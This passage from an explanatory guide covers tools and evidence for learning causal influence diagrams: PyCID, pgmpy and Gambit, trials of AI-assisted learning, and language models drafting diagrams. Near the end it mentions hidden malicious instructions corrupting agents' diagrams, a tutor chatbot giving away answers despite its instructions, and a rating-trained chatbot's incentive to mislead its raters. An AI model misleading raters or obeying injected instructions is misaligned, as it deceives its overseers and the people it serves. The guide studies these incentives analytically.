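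The Python version may also cause trouble. PyCID 0.8.2 requires Python 3.8 or later, and its developers uploaded it using 3.9, but that doesn't show whether it installs on the newest versions. A user opened an issue called "Cannot install pycid thru pip" in early 2024, and it was still open that summer, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests*. The issue's title doesn't give the cause.

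Someone who wants PyCID on their own computer should create a fresh environment with Python 3.9 and ask for an older pgmpy:

`python3 -m pip install pycid "pgmpy<1.0"`

If PyCID needs a particular older version, pip can still select it. The Colab notebooks are worth trying first, but they also depend on which versions Colab installs.

The library seems to be unmaintained. According to Ecosyste.ms, its code last changed on 19 September 2023, and an automated check in August 2025 scored the project 0 out of 10 for maintenance. The library had 109 stars on GitHub and 41 downloads in a month, so a user with an unusual error message is unlikely to find the answer online. One of the issues open in 2024 was a failure to calculate a Nash equilibrium in a game whose players forget nothing, so it's wise to check any important equilibrium by hand or in another program.

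Age matters less here than for most software because the incentive tests apply theorems about graphs, which have not changed since 2021. A reader who gets the notebooks running can trust them for small diagrams with known answers.

### What PyCID cannot compute

PyCID's incentive tests cover diagrams with one decision. In their 2021 paper, Fox and colleagues listed four likely extensions: incentives in diagrams with several decisions, support for structural causal models (SCMs), more concepts from game theory, and incentives for several agents. Only the game theory has clearly been added, with mixed equilibria in version 0.8. The other three do not appear in the release notes up to 0.8.2. In mid-2024, requests for SCM support and for a multi-agent value of information test were still open.

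Despite the limit to one decision, an analyst can still model problems with several steps, either by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision or by analysing one step at a time and treating later actions as chance nodes. The second approach suits the *MONA* theorem, which is about the incentives behind a single action.

PyCID has no command for counterfactuals because it lacks SCMs. We can get round this by making the noise its own node. In the invented click model from the first section, this node can have five equally likely values, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which give exactly the same click rates as a random number between 0 and 1. The click is then a fixed function of the user's engagement, the post and the noise.

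1. An engaged user clicked on a political post, so her noise was below 0.8. Asking the network for the noise given these facts leaves four values, each with probability 1/4.
2. Replace the noise node's probabilities with these, and set the post to the other kind.
3. She clicks only if the noise is 0.1, so the probability is 25%, as before.

The common mistake is to do all this in one query, by setting the post to the other kind and entering the click as known. The answer would then be about a user who clicked on the other post, when the actual user clicked on the original one.

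### Other tools, task by task

| Tool | Best use | Tasks | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCID 0.8.2 | incentive tests, small games | interventions in 2, 4 to 7 | SCMs, incentives with several decisions |
| pgmpy 1.1.2 | Bayesian networks, interventions, counterfactuals | 1, 2, part of 7 | decision and utility nodes |
| pyAgrum | influence diagrams, including those with limited memory | part of 4 and 7 | incentive tests, games |
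| Gambit 16.6.0 | equilibria of small games | 5 | causal graphs |
| OpenSpiel | training agents to play games | part of 5 | causal graphs |
| DAGitty | d-separation practice in a browser | 1 | decisions and utilities |
| DoWhy | estimating effects from data | none of the eight directly | decisions and utilities |
| The working group's LaTeX package | drawing CIDs for a paper | presenting 3 | any calculation |

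pgmpy is the safest choice for someone who wants a maintained library. Ankan and Textor, in *pgmpy*, describe a toolkit for learning, querying and simulating Bayesian networks, and its developers released pgmpy 1.1.2 in April 2026. It can compute counterfactuals as well as interventions. It has no special support for decisions, but a short loop over the possible strategies can fill the gap. For the entrepreneur with the market survey, the loop would try all eight rules and keep the one with the highest expected utility, 3.25.

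Since version 1.0.0, pgmpy can also load a graph written in DAGitty's format. A student can draw a graph in DAGitty, practise d-separation on it in the browser, and then load it into Python to add probabilities.

pyAgrum is the better choice for single-agent decision problems, especially if the agent forgets what it saw earlier. In 2021, Fox and colleagues found it hard to install and noted that it didn't cover causal or multi-agent influence diagrams. It does have material on ordinary causal models. aGrUM's *Smoking, Cancer and causality*, a notebook based on an example in Pearl's *Causality*, starts with a population in which 40% of people smoke, and 30% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers have cancer. Overall, 18% have cancer. If smoking causes the whole difference, making everybody smoke would raise the figure to 30%. If a hidden common cause explains all of it, the figure would stay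 at 18%. It's a good exercise to build both networks and check that they give the same observed data.

Gambit solves games written as tables or trees. Its stable manual covers release 16.6.0, but its *Install* page lists 17.0.0-beta.1 as the current stable release. Newcomers who don't need new features should probably avoid a version labelled "beta". Most new users should install the Python package, PyGambit, with `pip install pygambit`. The first tutorial solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the next two cover games in tree form and a simple version of poker.

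Several good textbooks give their solutions only to instructors, as the game theory section noted, but students can also use Gambit to check their answers to any small numerical exercise. For the taxis that choose at the same time, Gambit should find the two pure equilibria and the mixed one, in which each taxi picks the expensive hotel 80% of the time. It won't explain the reasoning, so students should write out their own solution first.

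OpenSpiel, from Google DeepMind, is a collection of games and learning algorithms. It suits researchers who want to see what trained agents do in a game, not just what its equilibria are. For those who need both, Gambit's *Detailed table of contents* lists a tutorial on using Gambit and OpenSpiel together.

DoWhy can wait until a researcher has real data and needs to estimate an effect from it.

### What code teaches well

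The software's main benefit is quick feedback. A useful routine is to draw a diagram on paper, write down the four lists of incentives, run the tests and explain every difference between the lists and the results. Each round takes a few minutes, and readers can invent as many exercises as they like, which makes up for the lack of exercises in *Agent Incentives*.

Writing a test from scratch teaches even more, because the programmer has to know exactly what the criterion requires. In NetworkX, the test for an instrumental control incentive needs only the graph and one further line:

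```python
import networkx as nx

G = nx.DiGraph([("O", "M"), ("M", "P"), ("O", "I"),
                ("P", "I"), ("P", "C"), ("I", "C")])
nx.descendants(G, "P") & (nx.ancestors(G, "C") | {"C"})
```

The last line finds every node that is downstream of the posts and is either clicks or upstream of clicks. It returns I and C, which is PyCID's list minus the decision. This version doesn't need PyCID, so people who have trouble installing it can still learn the criteria.

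PyCID can also generate random diagrams, which are useful for testing a conjecture before trying to prove it. The user chooses the number of nodes, decisions, utilities and arrows. A reader who suspects that any variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the one for value of control could generate a thousand diagrams with one decision each and check every variable except the decision itself. They would find no exceptions, and a few of the diagrams would suggest why. A directed path from the decision through X to the utility includes a directed path from X to the utility. The minimal reduction leaves that second path intact, because it removes only arrows into the decision, and the path can't contain one of those without creating a loop.

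The reverse conjecture fails in the recommender, where O and M pass the test for value of control but not the one for an instrumental control incentive. One counterexample is enough to reject a conjecture, even after a thousand successes, which don't prove it. It's best to start with small diagrams because the function for random diagrams keeps drawing them until one fits the user's conditions, and it sometimes hangs forever, an issue still open in 2024.

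Drawing probabilities at random can show that a report may be worthless even when the graph test is positive. Suppose a state is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. An agent sees a report that is right with probability a, then scores 1 for guessing the state correctly and 0 otherwise. Both p and a are at least 0.5. The agent scores p on average by always guessing 1 and a by following the report, so the report is worth a − p if a is larger and nothing otherwise. If we draw both numbers at random between 0.5 and 1, the graph test is positive every time, but the report is worthless half the time. That fraction depends on how we drew the numbers, so it isn't an estimate of how common such incentives are in real systems.

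### What code cannot teach

No library can determine which variables belong in the graph. If someone draws the recommender without the user's later opinions (I), with arrows from O and P straight to clicks, PyCID will list only P and C as possible targets of an instrumental control incentive. That list is correct for that graph, so the output gives no sign that a variable is missing. pgmpy can use a language model to propose arrows, but someone still has to judge whether they are right.

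A typing error can have a similar effect. Because PyCID treats every unfamiliar name in the list of arrows as a new chance node, writing `("i", "C")` instead of `("I", "C")` creates a sixth variable and breaks the path from posts through opinions to clicks. The tests would then wrongly find no incentive for I. Drawing the diagram with `rec.draw()` before running any test makes the stray node easy to see.

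A wrongly omitted arrow is harder to spot, because nothing in the picture looks out of place. One precaution is to write down a reason for each missing arrow and show the list to someone who knows the training pipeline. The recommender's five variables form ten pairs, and six of those have arrows, so the list has only four entries. For M and C, for example, the reason would be that the algorithm's model of the user can affect clicks only by changing which posts the algorithm shows. That is true if engineers reward the algorithm for real clicks, but false if they reward it for clicks that the model predicts.

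## What do studies show about how people learn this material?

The most relevant experiments tested undergraduates, school pupils and professional programmers. None compared ways for a machine learning researcher to learn this material, such as starting with a causality textbook or with the alignment papers, so they offer only indirect evidence about that choice. None taught game theory either, so applying their results to task 5 (solving a small game) is more speculative. Most suggest that learners should attempt problems themselves and then get feedback. Help that does the reasoning for learners tends to improve their homework more than their exam results.

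### Five experiments with a course on causal reasoning

*Replacing Lecture with Web-Based Course Materials*, by Scheines, Leinhardt and colleagues, is the closest match in subject matter. It describes five experiments from 2000 and 2001 with more than 650 students at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Pittsburgh. The students took a term-long introductory course on causal and statistical reasoning. Some went to two lectures a week, while the others worked through 17 online modules and could not attend the lectures. The modules included simulations and, after about every page, two or three optional multiple-choice questions with feedback. Lecture students got the same text on paper, with written exercises in place of the interactive ones. Both groups had a weekly discussion class and took the same exams.

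In the first year, everyone who asked for lectures got them. Those who asked for the online version entered a lottery, and two-thirds of them won. Comparing winners with losers gives a fair test of the online version among students who wanted it. Final exam scores did not differ significantly in either term, though the online students were slightly ahead in the first and slightly behind in the second. In the first term, they did better on the exam questions that had also appeared in a test at the start of the course.

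Students who wanted the online course but lost the lottery sat in the same lectures as students who had chosen lectures, yet scored about 2 or 3 percentage points higher. In the second year, all the students chose their own format, so any lead for the online group could partly reflect who chose it. At Pittsburgh, that lead was about 2.9 points on the final exam, and the difference between the students who preferred each format could account for all of it. Scheines and colleagues conclude that replacing lectures did no harm and probably some good. The evidence that it did no harm is stronger than the evidence that it helped.

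The online students' 2.9-point advantage on the exam is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. Among students who attended the same number of discussion classes, online students scored 5.3 points higher, which is the direct effect. But online students' attendance at these classes was 10.2 percentage points lower, and each additional percentage point of attendance was associated with 0.233 more points on the exam. The indirect effect is therefore −10.2 × 0.233 = −2.4 points, and the total is 5.3 − 2.4 = 2.9 points.

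This calculation makes a good exercise on colliders. Suppose conscientious students attend more classes and also do better in exams for other reasons. Attendance is then a collider on the path

online → attendance ← conscientiousness → exam.

Comparing students with equal attendance opens this path. An online student who attends as often as a lecture student is probably more conscientious, because online students generally attend less. The estimated direct effect of 5.3 would then be too high. The total effect of 2.9 doesn't have this problem, because estimating it doesn't require holding attendance fixed.

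Active study habits went with better results. Among lecture students at Pittsburgh, attending discussion classes predicted final exam scores about four times as strongly as attending lectures. Online students attempted only about half of the optional questions, and those who attempted more did better. Students who often printed the modules tended to skip the questions, which the printouts left out. Among students who had the same starting score and printed equally often, those who were one standard deviation higher in the share of questions attempted scored, on average, 0.35 standard deviations higher on the final exam.

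These figures come from 52 students who chose their own study habits. Diligent students may attempt more questions and also revise more, so the questions may matter less than the figures suggest. Scheines and colleagues used causal discovery software to choose among 1,024 graphs of their five variables, but none of those graphs included a hidden cause such as diligence. Still, answering the questions takes little effort, so they are worth answering when working through the Primer. They are also worth discussing with a colleague, since a person studying alone has no weekly class.

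### What teachers have noticed

Forney and Mueller (2022), in *Causal Inference in AI Education*, describe teaching causality to high school students and to undergraduates on a reinforcement learning course. They stress that their evidence is anecdotal. Their students treated d-separation exercises as puzzles and seemed to enjoy them more than symbolic calculations with probabilities. The students also liked stories that illustrated the rules. In the story for colliders, a bell rings if two housemates' coins match, so anyone who hears it and sees one coin knows how the other landed.

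Students struggled with hidden common causes unless the teacher explained both where the hidden variable belonged in the graph and how it changed the answer. Forney and Mueller also warn that first lessons on counterfactuals are often too formal and heavy on notation, which is a weak reason to read the Primer before chapter 7 of Pearl's *Causality*.

Two of their exercises suit people who train models. In the first, training intensity (X) affects an athlete's skill (Z), which affects performance (Y):

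Z = 2X + noise, Y = 3Z + noise.

A linear model that predicts Y from both X and Z gives X a weight of almost 0, because including Z blocks the chain from X to Y. A model that uses only X gives it a weight of about 6, which is the true effect on Y of intervening to raise X by 1. In the second exercise, an athlete's salary depends on performance and negotiating skill, which are independent of each other. A model that predicts negotiating skill from performance and salary gives performance a weight of about −1, because salary is a collider. Each exercise takes a few lines of PyTorch.

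In a randomised experiment, Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024, *Casual language and statistics instruction*) gave statistics students descriptions of research findings and varied the wording. The wording affected how readily students concluded that one thing had caused another, though the topic of the research seemed to matter much more. The study did not cover teaching causal graphs, but wording could also mislead someone who draws a diagram from a written description of a training pipeline. It is therefore worth checking each arrow against the code.

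### Learning to program with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial whose participants most resemble machine learning researchers. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

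The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The score gap was widest on debugging questions. The group without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

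Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
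| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. But some people got AI to write code and still understood it well. The lowest scores came from people who asked the AI to fix one error after another. Learners may be tempted to handle PyCID's installation problems and error messages the same way. That may be harmless for installation problems, since fixing them teaches nothing about incentives, but it is riskier for errors in the diagram.

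### Trials in mathematics and other subjects

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of two kinds of AI help with nearly 1,000 high school students. The trial ran in Turkey in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of full solutions.

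GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor mostly avoided this harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that avoiding harm is not the same as a gain, and the students who had used GPT Tutor had no clear advantage when they worked without it.

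A trial at Carnegie Mellon University is closer to task 8 (following a proof). In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied 153 students in a course on logic, sets and writing proofs. A random half got access to two AI tools about one midterm exam earlier than the rest. One tool was a chatbot, and the other commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt.

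Early access to the tools raised homework scores by 2.6 points but did not improve results on the next exam. The estimated effect on the exam was −2.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 0.7), so a large benefit is unlikely. Once everyone had access, scores on the following exam were about 3 points lower for every 100 messages a student had sent to the chatbot. There was no such pattern for requests for comments on a proof. This second comparison wasn't randomised, and less confident students used the tools more. Chen and colleagues adjusted for confidence and previous exam scores, but students who were struggling for other reasons may also have sent more messages.

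Other trials found that AI helped. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test straight afterwards, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Some students broke the rules on the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the immediate gain, but nobody did on the second. The average effect in 14 other experiments was also positive, at 0.19 standard deviations.

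KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports an even larger gain in an experiment by Gregory Kestin and colleagues. Fewer than 200 students learned one topic in class and another from an AI tutor, in random order. They learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The developers gave the tutor the correct solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try each problem first. Staff supervised the sessions over Zoom, so the result doesn't show that students would use the tutor as carefully on their own.

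### Why tutoring and giving answers have different effects

The main difference is who does the step that the later test requires. GPT Base could do it for the student, whereas GPT Tutor's hints left the student something to work out. Bastani and colleagues compared the two in one trial, which is better evidence than a comparison between trials with different subjects and tests. Contractor and Reyes's results fit the same pattern. Students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Students who used AI mainly for explanations kept most of their gain on the unaided test. However, only 9% of AI users relied on it purely to write, so the estimate for that group is very uncertain.

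Telling a chatbot to act as a tutor may not stop it from giving away solutions. The chatbot in the Carnegie Mellon trial was told not to give final answers or whole proof steps, but it revealed more of a solution when a student replied "I don't know, tell me". It was harder to get solutions this way from the tool that required an attempt first.

A student learning causal inference could ask a chatbot whether the recommender's model of the user is d-separated from clicks given the posts. The answer is no, but a student who only reads it doesn't practice finding the open path. It would be better to list every path, mark each as open or blocked, and then ask the chatbot whether any marks are wrong. For tasks 1, 4 and 5, students can get the same kind of feedback from DAGitty, PyCID and Gambit, which apply exact rules and are less likely than a chatbot to give a wrong answer confidently.

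Study time matters too. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups 35 minutes, and students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Outside the lab, people can stop sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an observational study of millions of answers on a mathematics platform, links generative AI to shorter study time and less learning. A researcher who sets aside an evening to study the incentive criteria could therefore spend any time that AI saves on another diagram.

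Having answers readily available may also make people less willing to keep trying when a problem is hard. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that gave the solution when they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved fewer of these and skipped more, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

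Some of the disagreement comes from what each trial measured. Kestin's students took a test at the end of each lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they would remember later. It also compared the tutor with a class, while Bastani's trial compared AI with ordinary practice. A tutor can be much better than a plain assistant without being better than other good teaching. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used a new AI learning system learned 0.56 standard deviations more than people with a plain assistant. Their advantage over people taught by an AI set up as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

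The feedback also has to be correct. One Carnegie Mellon student tried to count five-card hands with exactly two jacks by choosing two jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each. This method misses hands in which the other cards share a rank, so it gives 6 × 220 × 64 = 84,480 hands instead of 6 × 17,296 = 103,776. The chatbot wrongly told the student that the method counted some hands more than once.

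That chatbot used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Current models are much stronger and should make fewer mistakes like this. They are also better at doing the whole task, which makes it more tempting to let them. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of skill with coding agents than with their chat assistant, because an agent's user doesn't have to think about what to ask.

### Language models that draw diagrams

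It may be sensible to hand some of the work to a language model if the aim is to analyse an AI system rather than pass an exam. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), language models build causal influence diagrams (CIDs) with PyCID. A model reads its instructions and the actions available to it, then adds nodes and arrows one at a time. A separate function checks the result for loops and disconnected parts. The program then adds a text version of the diagram to the model's prompt, with an instruction to consider the consequences before acting. The model can update the diagram after each step.

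This made agents more cautious. A GPT-4o agent that controls a phone refused 80% of risky tasks, 54 percentage points more than when a prompt told it to think about safety first. On a test with dangerous code, it refused 47% of the time, versus 31% with a similar safety prompt.

These results don't show that the diagrams were correct, because Hahm and colleagues measured what the agents did and did not compare their diagrams with ones drawn by experts. On the dangerous code, GPT-4o refused as often with diagrams by the smaller GPT-4o mini as with its own. This suggests that even a rough diagram can prompt an agent to look for risks. When messages contained hidden malicious instructions, two of the four models sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

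The automatic check would not find the most serious errors in an incentive analysis. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on ratings from people who read its answers. A model might draw the following arrows:

- question → answer
- question → rating
- answer → rating

A more careful analyst would add the rater's belief about whether the answer is true:

- question → answer
- question → belief
- answer → belief
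- belief → rating

Both diagrams are connected and have no loops, so both pass. But only the second has a path from the answer through the rater's belief to the rating, which means there could be an instrumental control incentive on that belief. Someone who used the first diagram would not think to ask whether the chatbot could gain by misleading its raters.

The utility nodes also need checking. Hahm and colleagues ask for safety nodes, such as "Privacy Violation", as well as helpfulness nodes. That makes sense for guiding an agent, since it reminds the agent what to avoid. But in an incentive analysis, a utility node has to represent what training rewards. If the company rewards only completed tasks, adding a safety node would make the system look more careful than its training encourages it to be.

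### What a person still has to check

The tasks differ in how much an analyst can safely hand over:

| Task | What software or a language model can do | What a person must check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independences | DAGitty tests any pair of variables | that the known variables are the right ones |
| 2. Interventions and counterfactuals | pgmpy computes interventions, and each step of a counterfactual if the noise has its own node | that the functions are plausible, and that a counterfactual keeps the noise from the actual case |
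| 3. Drawing a CID | a language model can propose one | every variable, every arrow and every missing arrow |
| 4. Incentive criteria | PyCID applies all four | which part of the system counts as the agent, and that "could" doesn't become "does" |
| 5. Small games | Gambit finds the equilibria | who moves when, and what each player sees |
| 6. Dependence between decisions | PyCID tests it | hidden common causes |
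| 7. Code | a language model can write it | that it gives the right answer on an example solved by hand |
| 8. Proofs | a language model can explain or write one, and a proof checker can verify a formal version | that the definitions and assumptions fit the real system |

People most need to be able to do task 3 without help, because no program can compare a diagram with the world. Checking someone else's diagram takes nearly the same knowledge as drawing one. To notice that the rater's belief is missing, an analyst has to know why a variable in the middle of a path matters, which requires being able to do tasks 1 and 4. Someone who has always let PyCID apply the criteria can read its output but may not notice when it should have been different.

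The routine part of tasks 5 and 7 is the safest to hand over. An analyst who has solved the taxi game by hand once or twice loses little by letting Gambit solve the next twenty, as long as someone checks the rules of each game. An analyst also loses little by handing over code whose output can be compared with a known answer.

Hahm and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their results are weak evidence of how well current models draw diagrams. Researchers can test a current model in an afternoon by drawing the CID of a training setup they know well, asking the model to draw one from the code, and comparing the two diagrams arrow by arrow. The recommender and the grade predictor are poor choices because their published diagrams may be in the model's training data. An unpublished setup is better. Researchers can then change one detail that should add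 or remove an arrow, such as whether the reward comes from real clicks or predicted ones, and see whether the model's diagram changes too.
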